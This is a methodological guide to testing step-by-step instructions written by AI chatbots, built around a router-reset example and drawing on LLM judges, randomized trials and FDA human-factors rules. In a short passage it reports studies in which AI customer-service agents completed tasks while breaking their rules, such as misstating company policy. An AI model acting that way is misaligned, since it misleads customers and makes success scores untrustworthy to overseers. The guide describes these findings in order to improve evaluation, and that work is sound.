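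Rahmani and colleagues also collected 214 procedures from wikiHow articles created in 2026. The share of plans judged valid was 16.2 points lower on average for these than for the older articles, after adjusting for topic and length. The models may have memorised some of the older articles, but the newer set also differs in other ways, such as having shorter goal descriptions, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

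### Agreement with readers is not success in use

Both teams validated their judges against people who had only read the instructions, and nobody in either project carried out the steps. In StepBench, three readers labelled 200 plans, with an alpha of 0.612 for agreement among them, and the small judge agreed with the majority on 82.5%. If reading tends to miss a certain kind of fault, the people and the judge will both miss it, and this will count as agreement. For example, an expert who reads all ten router steps before judging them sees the warning in time, and so may not notice that it comes too late for someone following the steps in order. A language model that takes in the whole text at once probably has the same problem.

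The references have had little testing in use either. Of the 2,920 wikiHow articles behind StepBench, 96.1% had an expert co-author, but wikiHow's staff had physically tried the procedures in only 59, or 2%. For How2Everything, GPT-4.1 read the references and accepted 96.6% as reasonable. Chang and colleagues say that their score is a proxy and doesn't replace expert review or execution where safety matters.

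The obvious next step is to have people follow instructions that a judge has already rated, then compare the ratings with who reached the goal. No such study seems to have been published, though one may exist that is hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from *agent skills*, which are packages of written instructions that software agents load before a task. Researchers can measure whether agents do better with them.

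*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked it to pick the one that would help an agent more. It was right 46.4% of the time, no better than chance, and only 15.8% of the time when the skills differed in usefulness by at least 5%. In an example from the paper, the better skill listed specific problems and how to fix them, while the worse one gave general advice such as "resolve the contract before coding". A judge that is wrong this consistently is probably responding to something real in the text, perhaps polish. But this judge had no criteria or reference, and the skills were followed by agents, whose needs may differ from people's. The result is a reason to distrust a bare "which is better?" prompt, but weaker evidence against a judge that looks for critical failures.

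In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) screened 145 skills at the chip company NVIDIA. Of these, 94.5% passed a check against about fifty fixed rules on structure, and 86.2% passed an LLM judge. But the two sets of scores barely agreed on which skills were better, with a rank correlation of 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An instruction like "handle errors appropriately" satisfies a rule that looks for words about errors, but the judge marks it down because it doesn't say what to do. In live trials, agents did better with the skill than without it in 72.8% of 947 paired cases. The trials covered a different selection of skills from the screen, so these results can't show whether the judge picked the right ones. *SkillGenBench* (2026) reports a mismatch between scores for the written text and success in execution.

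One trial is not enough to judge a skill. *SkillEval* (2026) found that the same skill, word for word, could help much more on one task than on another, so the result of a single trial may depend as much on the task as on the text. *SkillCT* (2026) adds that trials are hard to run consistently for large public collections, because somebody has to build the tasks, set up the environment and run everything repeatedly. Both papers favour assessing the text separately, but the way to fix the single-trial problem is to run trials on more tasks and start states. Reading can find faults that those trials miss, but it can't show that the text works on those tasks.

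Asking the judge whether a particular follower could use the instructions may help a little. A customer-support system described in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) asks its judge whether a support specialist could resolve the case as well with the guidance as with the reference guidance, and takes the majority of three verdicts. Repeating the question reduces random variation, but all three verdicts come from the same model and can share the same mistake. A written explanation from the judge doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models' output often looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong.

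### Asking people whether they could follow the steps

Another check that takes little effort is to show the instructions to the people they are for and ask whether they could follow them. In *Helping the Helper*, Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people aged 63 to 91 online, showing them solutions that GPT-4o, an older model, had written for real problems with phones and tablets. When asked whether they felt able to follow a solution, participants answered "yes" 81.6% of the time and "maybe" 13.1%. The abstract combines the two answers and reports that participants found the solutions "highly actionable (94.7%)".

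Counting "maybe" as a yes is generous, but the bigger problem is that nobody tried the solutions. The survey also included only solutions that experts had rated correct, which made up 69% of GPT-4o's answers. Even if every "yes" meant a success, and the figures carried over from one group to the other, only about 56% of the original answers (0.69 × 0.816) would be both correct and followed. The participants were volunteers who already used mobile devices, and those who were more skilled with them were more likely to say yes.

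People can't easily judge in advance whether they will succeed at following instructions, because many faults are invisible until they act. The woman with the router would probably say she could follow all ten steps, since pressing a button with a paper clip sounds simple, especially when the instructions don't say to hold it for ten seconds. An omission can therefore raise the rating while lowering the chance of success. Similarly, many patients in the pill study who could state the instruction could not count out the dose.

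Sharifi and colleagues seem to have had a similar doubt about another part of their project. They had GPT-4o rephrase older people's questions but did not ask older people to judge the results, partly because people who struggle to describe a problem would probably struggle to judge a better description of it. They might also struggle to judge a solution. More generally, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

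The answers are still useful. Someone who says "no" may never start following the instructions, and can often point to the word that put them off. A tester can then change that word before recruiting anyone for a session.

### Which texts to send on to a trial

A screen is most useful for finding problems to fix. If a judge notices that a recipe has no cooking time, the tester can quickly confirm the omission and add a time before anyone cooks from it. The tester should check each complaint against the manual or the device, since a judge may object to a harmless difference like the shorter soak. It also takes little effort to compare many models or prompts by screening, provided their answers are about the same length.

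If the purpose is to find out how good the model is, the tester should not repair the instructions or drop the ones that fail screening, because people who use the chatbot will get the original text. If the failures are dropped, the completion rate will apply only to a hand-picked set, as the ratings from Sharifi and colleagues do.

Among the texts that pass, testers should first try those where a failure would be expensive or hard to undo, such as anything that erases settings. Device instructions should also come early, because a reader can't tell from the text whether a menu exists. Long procedures should come early too, because each extra step lowered the odds of passing by about 20% in How2Everything, and long sequences were much harder to put in order in StepBench. Instructions for recent products and texts on which two judges disagree are also good candidates. A short recipe that closely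 matches a well-tested one can wait.

The tester should also try some texts picked at random from both those that passed and those that failed. Suppose a judge passes 140 of 200 texts. If the tester tries only texts from the 140, they may learn how often a pass is wrong, but not how many of the other 60 would have worked. Trying ten of the 60 would give a rough estimate. The exception is texts that the judge flagged as dangerous, which an expert should look at first and nobody should follow just to check the judge.

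## Setting the goal, the start state, the pass mark and the comparison

Before anyone follows the chosen texts, the tester has to decide what counts as success, where each attempt starts and what to compare the results with. It is best to write these decisions down first, because afterwards it is tempting to pass a text that nearly worked. People who test manuals have a standard for this, ISO/IEC/IEEE 26513, *Requirements for testers and reviewers of information for users* (2017). It has separate clauses on reviewing a text, system testing and usability testing, and the usability clause covers objectives, measures and planning as well as the sessions. The 2017 edition is mainly about software. A revision, *Testing and reviewing of information for users* (2026), had reached its final draft by August 2026, and its scope includes hardware devices such as routers.

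### A goal that someone can check

A goal should describe a state rather than an action. The woman with the new phone could reset the router and still have no internet. She wants the phone online with a password she has chosen. The goal's wording determines which attempts pass. If the goal were only that the router accepts a new password, she could change the admin password by mistake and still pass.

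One way to test an outcome check is to run it on the start state, where it should fail. Part of the router check is that the password on the label no longer works. That is already true before the task starts, so this part alone would pass someone who had done nothing.

The check should also cover what the follower must not break. The man who wants quiet nights could choose a setting that silences strangers all day, so the tester should place a third call in the afternoon. If someone has to judge the result, as with glazed nuts, the plan should define a pass in advance, such as "the nuts do not stick together after cooling for half an hour".

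*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing a single primary outcome before the experiment. Otherwise, a tester who records completion, time, errors and satisfaction can often find one measure on which the instructions did well.

### Reaching the goal and following the steps

The outcome is whether the follower reached the goal, and adherence is whether they did what the text told them to do. Testers should score them separately, because either can go well without the other:

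| | Reached the goal | Did not reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed the steps** | The text worked from this start state | The text is probably at fault, as when she presses the reset button briefly because step 3 gives no time |
| **Departed from the steps** | The follower may have rescued a bad text, as when she holds the button down out of annoyance | The cause could be a slip, a confusing layout or a step that nobody could follow |

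Software agents often succeed without following their instructions. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, checked AI customer-service agents on simulated shop and airline tasks. Between 27% and 78% of the successes the benchmark reported included a violation, such as misstating the company's policy. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score. But a common violation was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, which often makes no difference to the customer. A count of violations is therefore of little use until the tester has separated those that matter from those that don't.

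Those agents had a duty to obey their rules, but someone using a chatbot's recipe does not, and may be wise to ignore a bad step. Testers should therefore usually use adherence to diagnose what went wrong, not to decide whether an attempt passes. The exception is a step whose effect is not visible in the final state. A finished wound dressing looks the same whether or not the person washed their hands first, so a tester should make hand washing part of the goal.

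Some followers will put the instructions aside and work from memory. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis. This measures what happens when people receive the instructions, whether or not they use them. The tester can add a second analysis of those who used them, but those people may be more careful than the rest, which would make the instructions look better than they are.

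### Fixing and recording the start state

The tester should record the device's model and software version, the kind of account, any settings already changed, and the tools and materials available. The tester should also ask people about their prior knowledge before assigning them to groups, since someone who has just struggled with a router may describe themselves as less experienced than they would have before.

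Using the same start state for everyone makes comparisons cleaner, because differences between attempts come from the text or the follower. But some failures only show up when the start state varies. For example, the quiet-hours steps might never fail if the daughter's number were in the contacts at every session. A sensible compromise is to fix one state for the main comparison, then change one part of it at a time in a few extra sessions.

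The start state should also match what the AI was told. If the tester adds the router's exact model number to the question, the answer may be better than the one the woman would get, because she may not realise the number matters.

ISO/IEC's *Common Industry Format (CIF) for usability test reports* (2006) calls for enough detail about users, tasks, equipment, surroundings and the tester's role for another organisation to repeat the test. ISO withdrew it in 2025, and a newer standard for usability reports (ISO, 2025) also covers hardware and services. Reports of tests on home devices need this detail too, because an automatic update can move a menu from one day's sessions to the next.

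### A frozen text or a live conversation

The tester can save one answer and give everyone the same text, or let each follower talk to the model. Using the same text tests the writing alone. If four people get stuck at step 8, the tester knows which words to repair and can try the new version on others. But in real use people can reply to the model, and only a live test shows how it responds. If a user types "there is no Security Centre", the model might correct itself or invent another menu.

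A live conversation also tests how people ask for help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some of them used one of three language models. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants described the scenarios themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and fewer than 34.5% of those participants' final answers included one.

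Losses therefore occurred both when people asked and when they used the answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. A test that uses a frozen text, obtained by asking a complete and well-written question, won't measure the loss from asking. The size of the losses may be different for phones and routers, because the models were from 2024 and diagnosis is not a procedure.

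Live tests are harder to repeat because no two followers see the same text and the model can change. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance. One was planning a cybersecurity study and had seen what was nominally the same model start to refuse more requests, but could no longer get the earlier version. Testers should at least record the model version and date of every conversation and finish the sessions quickly.

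A middle course is to describe the problem to several people, have each write their own question, and save the model's answers unchanged. The test then still captures the effect of poor questions, and other people can follow the same answers later. Because it leaves out follow-up questions, it suits a test of first answers and will underrate a model that is good at recovering from its mistakes.

### Several answers to the same question

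A model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two people sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A tester who had saved only one of those conversations would have misjudged the model. When the researchers tested the models alone, they collected 60 answers per model for each scenario.

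Averages can hide this variation. Cao and colleagues ran each shop task four times with GPT-5, which succeeded in 79% of attempts. It completed 92% of tasks at least once, but only 58% all four times. Some of the variation will have come from the simulated customers, whose behaviour also varied between attempts. The 79% is the relevant figure for someone who asks only once. The other two show whether failures cluster in a few hard tasks or could happen on almost any task.

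A tester with several answers to test and time for 20 sessions has to choose how to divide the sessions among the answers. Giving one answer to 20 people shows how well that text works, but the model's next answer may be very different. Giving each of 20 answers to a different person covers the model's range better, but if an attempt fails, the tester can't easily tell whether the text was bad or the follower was unlucky. Testing four answers with five people each is a reasonable compromise, though five people per answer is too few to rank the four.

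### What to compare the instructions with

The *control arm* is the comparison group, which gets different instructions or none. *Uplift* is the gain in the completion rate over that group. Suppose 14 of 20 people get online with the chatbot's instructions, 4 of 20 with no instructions, 11 of 20 with web search and 17 of 20 with the manual. The same chatbot instructions then have an uplift of 50 percentage points over no instructions, 15 over web search and minus 15 over the manual.

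| Control arm | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | Do these instructions help at all? | Few people at home have nothing to consult |
| Web search | Is asking the model better than looking it up? | Search results now contain AI answers |
| The maker's manual | Are the steps as good as the official ones? | The manual may be poor, or hard to find at home |
| An expert's text | How far are the steps from the best available? | It costs more, and experts may skip what beginners need |

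A group with no instructions is still worth including when the task is easy. If most people can find the setting unaided, a high completion rate is little evidence that the instructions helped. If a company already prints a good manual, that manual is the natural comparison, and a tie might be a good result if the chatbot is easier to reach.

Web search is the hardest comparison to define. In the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the control group could use the internet only on laptops and phones supplied by the researchers, who blocked all known AI tools, including the summaries on search pages. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and could not message anyone for help. Some of the pages may still have been written by AI, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests, notes that such pages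 make the control less clean. It adds that participants may use AI tools at home between sessions, though this matters less for a test that takes an hour.

Bean and colleagues told their control group to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was internet search or their own knowledge. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. This kind of control is realistic, but as more people turn to AI by habit, the measured uplift will shrink even if the model is as good as before. Blocking AI keeps the comparison steadier over time, but fewer and fewer people live without AI. For testing advice to the public, the realistic control seems better, provided the tester records what people used.

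When there are few participants, the government guide *Usability testing* recommends having each person try both versions, with the starting version alternating from person to person. That works for finding information in a document, but someone who has found the reset button with one text already knows where it is when they start the next. *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026) avoided this problem by having 40 pairs of students do four different tasks, each with a different search tool, and rotating the combinations so that ten pairs did each task with each tool. A tester with only one task needs a separate group for each version.

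### Time limits, retries, help and stopping

In the textbook chapter *Usability Testing for User-Centered Design*, by Hinson, Barrett and Wilder-Burry, a session ends when the participant finishes the tasks or runs out of time. A short limit reflects how soon people give up at home, but people who are slow and on the right track will also fail. It is usually better to set a generous limit and record finishing times. The tester can then count how many people finished within 10 minutes and how many within 20, whereas a 10-minute limit would give only the first count.

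The test also needs a rule for retries. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a shopping agent that passed after taking 13 actions on a job that needed 9. Similarly, a person who gets online after three resets has reached the goal, but their instructions were worse than those of someone who needed only one. The tester can allow retries within the time limit and report how many people succeeded on the first try and how many succeeded eventually. The plan should also list what the tester may say and when they may step in, since any success after the tester steps in is an assisted completion.

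When a technical fault stopped the models in Bean and colleagues' study from responding, the researchers replaced the 98 people affected. That is fair in a test of the advice, but in a test of the whole service it would overstate how well the service works, because a person at home who gets no answer has not been helped. ISO/IEC/IEEE likewise limits the 2017 standard to evaluating the text, while noting that such tests can reveal problems in the product. If a router drops its connection because of a defect, the tester should therefore record a product fault and report how many sessions it affected.

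A test should have a stopping point before any dangerous or irreversible step. It is safest for the follower to stop there and show what they would do next, but then nobody learns whether the remaining steps work. A harmless stand-in, such as a spare router or water in a bleach bottle, lets the attempt continue, although people may be less careful when nothing is at stake. If neither is possible, an expert should review the step and nobody should carry it out.

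The plan also needs a rule for scoring deliberate stops. In another case from *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, an agent found the right holiday rental and stopped at the payment page, as its makers had trained it to do. The usual scoring method counted this as a failure, so the researchers added a "Safe Pass" for agents that do everything they are allowed to do. When testing instructions, it seems best to report such attempts separately, because counting them as failures penalizes caution and counting them as successes assumes that the untested steps would have worked.

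### Keeping testers blind to the source

A tester who expects the manual to work may wait longer before helping someone who is using it, or count a doubtful result as a pass. Somebody else should therefore hide the source of each text from the tester by putting the texts in the same layout, removing any names and labelling them with codes. Followers should not know the source either, because some people trust a chatbot more than a manual and others trust it less. In a live conversation followers will know the source, but the person who checks the outcome still doesn't need to know it.

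The manual may have pictures when the chatbot's answer has none. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the groups' interfaces differ only in the AI assistance, which would mean removing the pictures. That is right if the test is meant to show which wording is better. But for a device, the pictures may be the best part of the manual, so they should stay if the test is meant to decide which instructions to give customers, even though they reveal the source to observers.

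### A test plan for the router instructions

This plan tests a chatbot's written steps against the manufacturer's. The ten-step text with the planted faults is one of the four answers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do people get online as often with the chatbot's steps as with the manual's? |
| Goal | A new phone is online over the home Wi-Fi, with a password the follower chose |
| Outcome check | With mobile data off, the phone joins with the new password and opens a web page it has not opened before. A second phone then tries the password on the label, and the router refuses it. Both must happen within the time limit |
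| Adherence | From video, mark each step as followed, changed, skipped or not reached. This does not affect the outcome |
| Router | A spare with a red sticker and a recorded software version. Restore it from a backup before each session, with passwords the follower does not know |
| Other devices | A laptop and a television, both connected, and a phone that has never joined this network |
| Materials | Paper clips, a pen, and a folder of household papers that includes the internet provider's letter with the username and password |
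| Followers | 40 adults who use Wi-Fi at home and have never reset a router |
| Chatbot's texts | Four answers to one question in the woman's own words, from separate conversations with one model version on one day. Freeze them, change nothing, and give each to five people |
| Control arm | The manual's steps for the same task, without pictures, for the other 20 people |
| Assignment | A computer assigns people at random. A colleague prints all five texts in one layout with code letters |
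| Blinding | Neither the tester nor the followers know the sources. The person who runs the outcome check does not see the text |
| Time limit | 45 minutes, including restarts |
| Retries | Any number within the time limit. Record each press of the reset button |
| Help | None from outside. After 15 minutes without progress, the tester may step in, and any later success is an assisted completion |
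| Stop rule before the reset | Confirm the backup before the session. When the follower reaches for the reset hole, look for the red sticker. If it is missing, stop at once. If it is there, say nothing and note whether the follower has found the provider's letter |
| Other stops | If the follower gives up, record a failure. If the router or line breaks down, record a product fault and recruit a replacement |
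| Pass mark | At least 17 of the 20 people with the chatbot's texts reach the goal without help, and nobody erases the settings before finding the letter. Report the difference from the manual as well |

The tester doesn't mention the letter when the follower reaches the reset, because a reminder would make up for the late warning in step 7. If the router were the follower's own, the tester would have to stop them from resetting it until they had found the letter. The pass mark has a separate condition about the letter because the letter is always in the folder in this test, so a follower who resets too early can still get online, whereas someone at home may have thrown it away.

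## Running sessions with people

The router plan calls for 40 adults, a room and a tester to watch them. In early sessions, meant to find faults to repair, the tester can interrupt with questions and change the text between participants. In the final sessions, meant to determine whether the text works, the tester should interfere as little as possible. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) makes the same distinction, calling the early work formative evaluation and the final test validation. The FDA wrote it for products like infusion pumps and glucose meters, but many of its rules also suit a router.

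### Finding the right people

In *Introduction to Usability and Usability Testing*, Chong and Rice-Bailey suggest starting from data about actual users and writing a profile that every participant must match. The screening questions should ask what people have done, because "good with technology" means different things to different people. For the router, the tester could ask people what they did the last time their Wi-Fi stopped working, and whether friends or relatives ask them to fix devices. Anyone who works in IT or looks after their family's gadgets should not take part. The questions shouldn't reveal which answers qualify, since people who want the fee have a reason to give those answers even if they aren't true.

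Advice on using colleagues as test participants varies. The government guide *Usability testing* says that employees from a different team may be fine. *Usability Testing for User-Centered Design* allows colleagues in the pilot but not in the real test, and the FDA excludes the manufacturer's employees unless every user of the product is one. The stricter rules are better for testing instructions because, for example, a router company's employees probably know what an admin password is and many of its customers don't.

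Participants should also share the users' limitations. FDA gives the example of diabetes, which can damage eyesight and nerves, so tests of diabetes devices should include people with those problems. The router's passwords are in small print on a label, so some of the 40 participants should have poor eyesight.

### The pilot and the briefing

The tester first runs one or two pilot sessions to check that the backup restores properly, the reset hole is visible on camera and 45 minutes is long enough. Colleagues can serve as participants in these sessions. The tester leaves the pilot results out of the completion rate.

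At the start of a real session, the tester explains that the session is testing the instructions, not the participant, that the participant can stop at any time, and that the tester won't answer questions about the task. The tester then describes a situation, such as "You have a new phone, and nobody remembers the Wi-Fi password or the router's admin password. Get the phone online with a new Wi-Fi password that you choose." This description doesn't mention resetting the router because that would give away part of the method. Everyone should hear the same description. Otherwise, people pursue different goals and their problems are hard to compare.

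The FDA wants participants to have the product's instructions if real users would, but nobody should tell participants to use the instructions. In the router test, the tester can hand over the steps and say, "Use these however you like."

### Watching, helping and asking afterwards

The tester sits out of the follower's line of sight, or watches by video from another room, and keeps quiet. If the follower asks whether a button is the right one, the tester can give a neutral reply such as "What would you do if you were at home?" The FDA allows a telephone helpline in the test if real users would have one, but the person answering should be outside the room and not guide the follower through the tasks.

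The log should record what the follower did and leave the reasons for later. Anyone can check "pressed the button for one second" against the video, but "did not understand step 3" is a guess. The tester should define a hesitation in advance, for example as ten seconds without touching anything. FDA also wants testers to note repeated attempts and apparent confusion, which may point to errors that someone else would make. An abridged log of an invented session with the faulty router text might look like this:

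| Minute | Step | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Presses the reset button for one second | Use error |
| 5 | 5 | Types the password on the label three times, and the router refuses it | Repeated attempts |
| 8 | 5 | Touches nothing for 40 seconds, then goes back to step 3 | Hesitation |
| 9 | 3 | Picks up the paper clip, reads ahead to step 7, puts it down and looks for the provider's letter | Near miss |
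| 13 | 3 | Finds the letter and holds the button until the lights go out | Recovery |
| 22 | 8 | Finds no Security Centre and changes the admin password instead | Use error |
| 25 | 10 | Says, "It's saved. I'm done." | Reports success |
| 26 | – | The phone is still using the password on the label | Fails outcome check |

This participant believed she had succeeded, and a tester who took her word for it would have recorded a success. The tester should ask whether she has finished, and how sure she is, before anyone runs the outcome check.

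Under the plan, the tester may step in when a follower has made no progress for 15 minutes. Testers should give help in fixed stages so that they all give the same amount. The tester might first ask the follower to reread the current step, then say what is wrong, and finally do the step for them. Even the first stage counts as help, because a user at home has nobody to tell them to reread a step.

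The closing interview starts with open questions about the whole task and then covers each error in turn. FDA suggests neutral wording such as "What happened? How did that happen?" and wants testers to ask even when the cause seems obvious. People may not have noticed an error, or may have had a reason the tester didn't guess. In one of FDA's examples, several people testing a blood glucose meter skipped the disinfectant wipe. They had read the warning and knew the risk of infection, but said, "that's just not how I do it." Clearer wording would probably not have changed what they did.

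### Does thinking aloud change what people do?

Interviews depend on memory, so testers often ask people to *think aloud*, saying what is on their mind as they work. In the classic form, people say only what they are already thinking, and the tester says nothing except "keep talking". In the relaxed form, the tester also asks for reasons and opinions. These questions produce more useful comments, but they can change what the person does next. Asking the woman with the router why she pressed the button so briefly would practically tell her to hold it down.

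The alternative is to let people work silently and then talk through what they did, usually while watching a recording. Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, combined 29 studies that compared the two methods. The main results were:

- **Success:** Across 16 comparisons with 520 people, those who worked silently were about 4% more likely to complete a task. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6% less likely to 15% more likely, so there was no clear difference.
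- **Time on the task:** People took longer when they talked as they worked, by 0.43 standard deviations. In one of the studies, they took 26.1 minutes on average, compared with 21.5 for the silent group.
- **Problems found:** The average numbers were similar, but the studies disagreed. One found 16.8 problems per person with talking during the task and 9.0 with talking afterwards, while another found 13.1 and 16.0.

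Hertzum concludes that the choice has no effect on the number of problems found. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a moderate difference in either direction, so "no consistent effect" might be more accurate. The studies also mostly tested websites, games and office or healthcare software. Talking might interfere more when people follow written instructions, because they already have to read while acting.

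The FDA doesn't accept thinking aloud in validation tests, because people don't behave that way in real use. The evidence on success rates makes this rule look rather strict, but thinking aloud takes extra time, which matters if there is a time limit. A follower who would have finished in 43 minutes working silently could run out of time when thinking aloud. It therefore makes sense to have people think aloud in the early sessions and work silently in those that count towards the completion rate.

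What people say when reviewing a recording of their session can be fairly accurate. In one study that Hertzum cites, 88% of the screen items people mentioned afterwards matched a record of where they had looked. But reviewing a recording can make the session much longer, and watching one's own mistakes can be unpleasant. In a small study of frail older people, the researchers stopped three of the five review sessions because participants found them stressful. Participants asked to talk as they worked finished their sessions, but they went quiet as soon as they got stuck, which is when a tester most wants to hear from them.

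A third method is to have two people work together, so that they talk to each other. In *Employing think-aloud protocols and constructive interaction...*, van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens (2004) compared all three methods on a library's online catalogue. They found similar numbers and types of problems with each, but slightly preferred thinking aloud during the task for practical reasons. *Constructive interaction* (2006) analysed five paired sessions and found that partners talked mostly about getting the task done and described little. Even when both contributed equally, they did not always cooperate well. Pairs can still help find faults, but their completion rate applies only to pairs, since one partner may catch the other's mistake.

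### Scoring a session

Each session should produce several separate scores:

| Score | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unaided completion | The attempt passes the outcome check within the time limit, and the tester gave no help |
| Assisted completion | The attempt passes, but only after the tester said or did something that helped |
| Use errors | Count each action or missed action that led to an unintended result, and note the step and the cause |
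| Near misses | Count each time the follower was about to do harm, or had made an error that could cause it, and recovered in time |
| Time | Measure from when the follower gets the instructions until they say they have finished |
| Reported difficulty | Ask for a rating before the follower learns the result |

Suppose 13 of 20 people succeed unaided, 3 succeed with help and 4 fail. The completion rate is 65%, not 80%, and the three assisted completions go on a separate line. The Common Industry Format also had testers report assisted and unassisted results separately.

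The tester can use the fault list for instructions to code the causes of use errors. The FDA counts an error as a use error only if it did or could result in harm. That definition would exclude too much in a test of router instructions, where most errors only waste time. The FDA calls a near miss a "close call" and wants testers to discuss each one with the participant at the end. A participant can finish without help and still have a near miss, so instructions with a perfect completion rate may need repair.

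Average completion times can mislead because they usually include only the people who finished. If everyone gets online using one text but the slower half fail using another, the second text will have the faster average. The FDA advises against timing tasks unless speed matters medically, as it does with a defibrillator. Time is still useful for comparing household instructions with similar completion rates.

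### How sessions go wrong

The most common problem is probably that the tester helps the follower, for example by leaning forward when they reach for the wrong button or saying "mm-hm" after a correct step. One sign of this in the log is that long hesitations end just after the tester speaks or moves. Completion rates may also differ between testers. If 9 of 10 people succeed with one tester and 5 of 10 with another, the gap could easily be chance, but somebody else should still watch both sets of recordings and change the score to "assisted" for any success that followed a hint.

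Participants who already know the product may hold the reset button for ten seconds although step 3 doesn't tell them to, or go straight to the Wireless page without looking for a Security Centre. They finish quickly, skip steps and succeed about equally often with any text. Their results raise the completion rate but hide differences between the chatbot's steps and the manual's. The tester can check for prior knowledge by asking participants in the interview how they knew what to do.

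A staged workspace removes problems that people have at home. If the paper clip and the provider's letter are lying beside the router, nobody has to search for them, and the late warning in step 7 delays no one. The data will contain almost no pauses for finding things, and people may say afterwards that they assumed they had everything they needed. The folder of household papers in the plan reduces this problem, but a few sessions in people's own homes, using a spare router, would be a better check.

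Staging a test can also create errors. In another of FDA's examples, a participant didn't check a component's expiry date because they didn't expect a test to include expired parts. FDA calls this a "test artifact" and accepts that such an error may need no repair. But it warns that many such explanations in a report may mean the test was too unlike real use and that the maker should run it again.

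### The rules for medical devices and medicines

The FDA guidance on devices is the strictest practice described here, although its recommendations aren't legally binding. The manufacturer first identifies the *critical tasks*, those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. The validation test must cover all of them, with success defined in advance for each. It should include at least 15 people from each group of users, so at least 30 for a device used by both nurses and patients.

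The manufacturer then looks for the root cause of every use error, close call and reported difficulty. It works out which part of the product was involved, asks the participant what happened, considers what harm could follow and decides whether to change the design. In a hypothetical example, three people start flushing the tubing of an infusion pump before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two people who made no error say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests again, and nobody makes the mistake.

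There is no pass mark such as 95% success, because the aim is to find and remove causes of harm. After a serious error, a manufacturer has to show with new test data that its revised instructions work, rather than just promise to improve them. Retesting after a change is a good rule for AI-written instructions too, since a sentence added to fix one problem may cause another.

FDA issued a new version of the guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a consultancy, lists the changes as updated definitions, a shorter section on documentation and a deleted appendix on how to structure reports. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) finds no fundamental change in what FDA expects of validation tests. A companion guidance from May 2026 sets out how much of this evidence a manufacturer should submit. In FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information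 in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, staff explain that the companion changes the paperwork but not the standard of testing.

For nonprescription medicines, FDA distinguishes understanding a label from acting on it. A label comprehension study tests whether people understand the label, a self-selection study tests whether they can tell if the medicine is suitable for them, and an actual use study records what they do with it. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) covers the first type and warns that comprehension data "do not predict consumer behavior", which fits the results of the pill-counting study. It recommends testing comprehension before running an actual use study with the same label.

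People following AI instructions also have to self-select. The woman with the router has to recognise whether the steps are for her model, and a test that supplies a matching router doesn't check whether she can. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) lets companies apply to sell some medicines without a prescription if they add a further condition that ensures people choose or use them correctly. A chatbot could similarly withhold reset steps until the user types in the model number from the label.

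The rules for these studies are still developing. RAPS reports that a trade association told FDA its expectations were unclear, unpredictable and overly burdensome. In talks with the industry, FDA agreed that new guidance would help more than formally assessing individual study protocols in advance.

The main standard for products in general is IEC/IEEE 82079-1, whose 2019 edition covers instructions for anything from a tin of paint to industrial machinery. It treats the instructions as part of the product and sets requirements for the whole process of producing them, including review and testing. It is much broader than FDA's guidance but less specific about how to run a session.

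### Text that changes with every request

All these rules assume that the maker writes one document, tests it and gives the same document to every customer. FDA says the instructions in a validation test should be the final version, identical to what the maker would sell with the device. But a chatbot writes a new answer to each request, so all 20 people in the router test may succeed and the next customer may still get steps that nobody has tried.

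Problems are also harder to fix in a chatbot's answers than in a manual. If step 3 of a manual doesn't say how long to hold the button, the writer adds the time and every later copy has it. A company can change the chatbot's model, its standing instructions or the documents it consults, but it can't be sure the missing time will appear in every answer, and the change may affect answers about other products.

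Updates are a further problem, because a new version of the model can change the instructions even if the app looks identical. In one example from the FDA briefing, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut. The company needs to submit only a short explanation because the screens, labelling and use stay the same. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a model that writes instructions, because users see and act on what the model writes.

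A tester can deal with this by testing a sample of answers. The tester collects real questions about routers, gets an answer to each and has people follow them. This gives a completion rate for the service as a whole, at least for that version of the model and that mix of questions. A small sample will probably miss rare, dangerous answers. If one answer in 100 is dangerous, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none.

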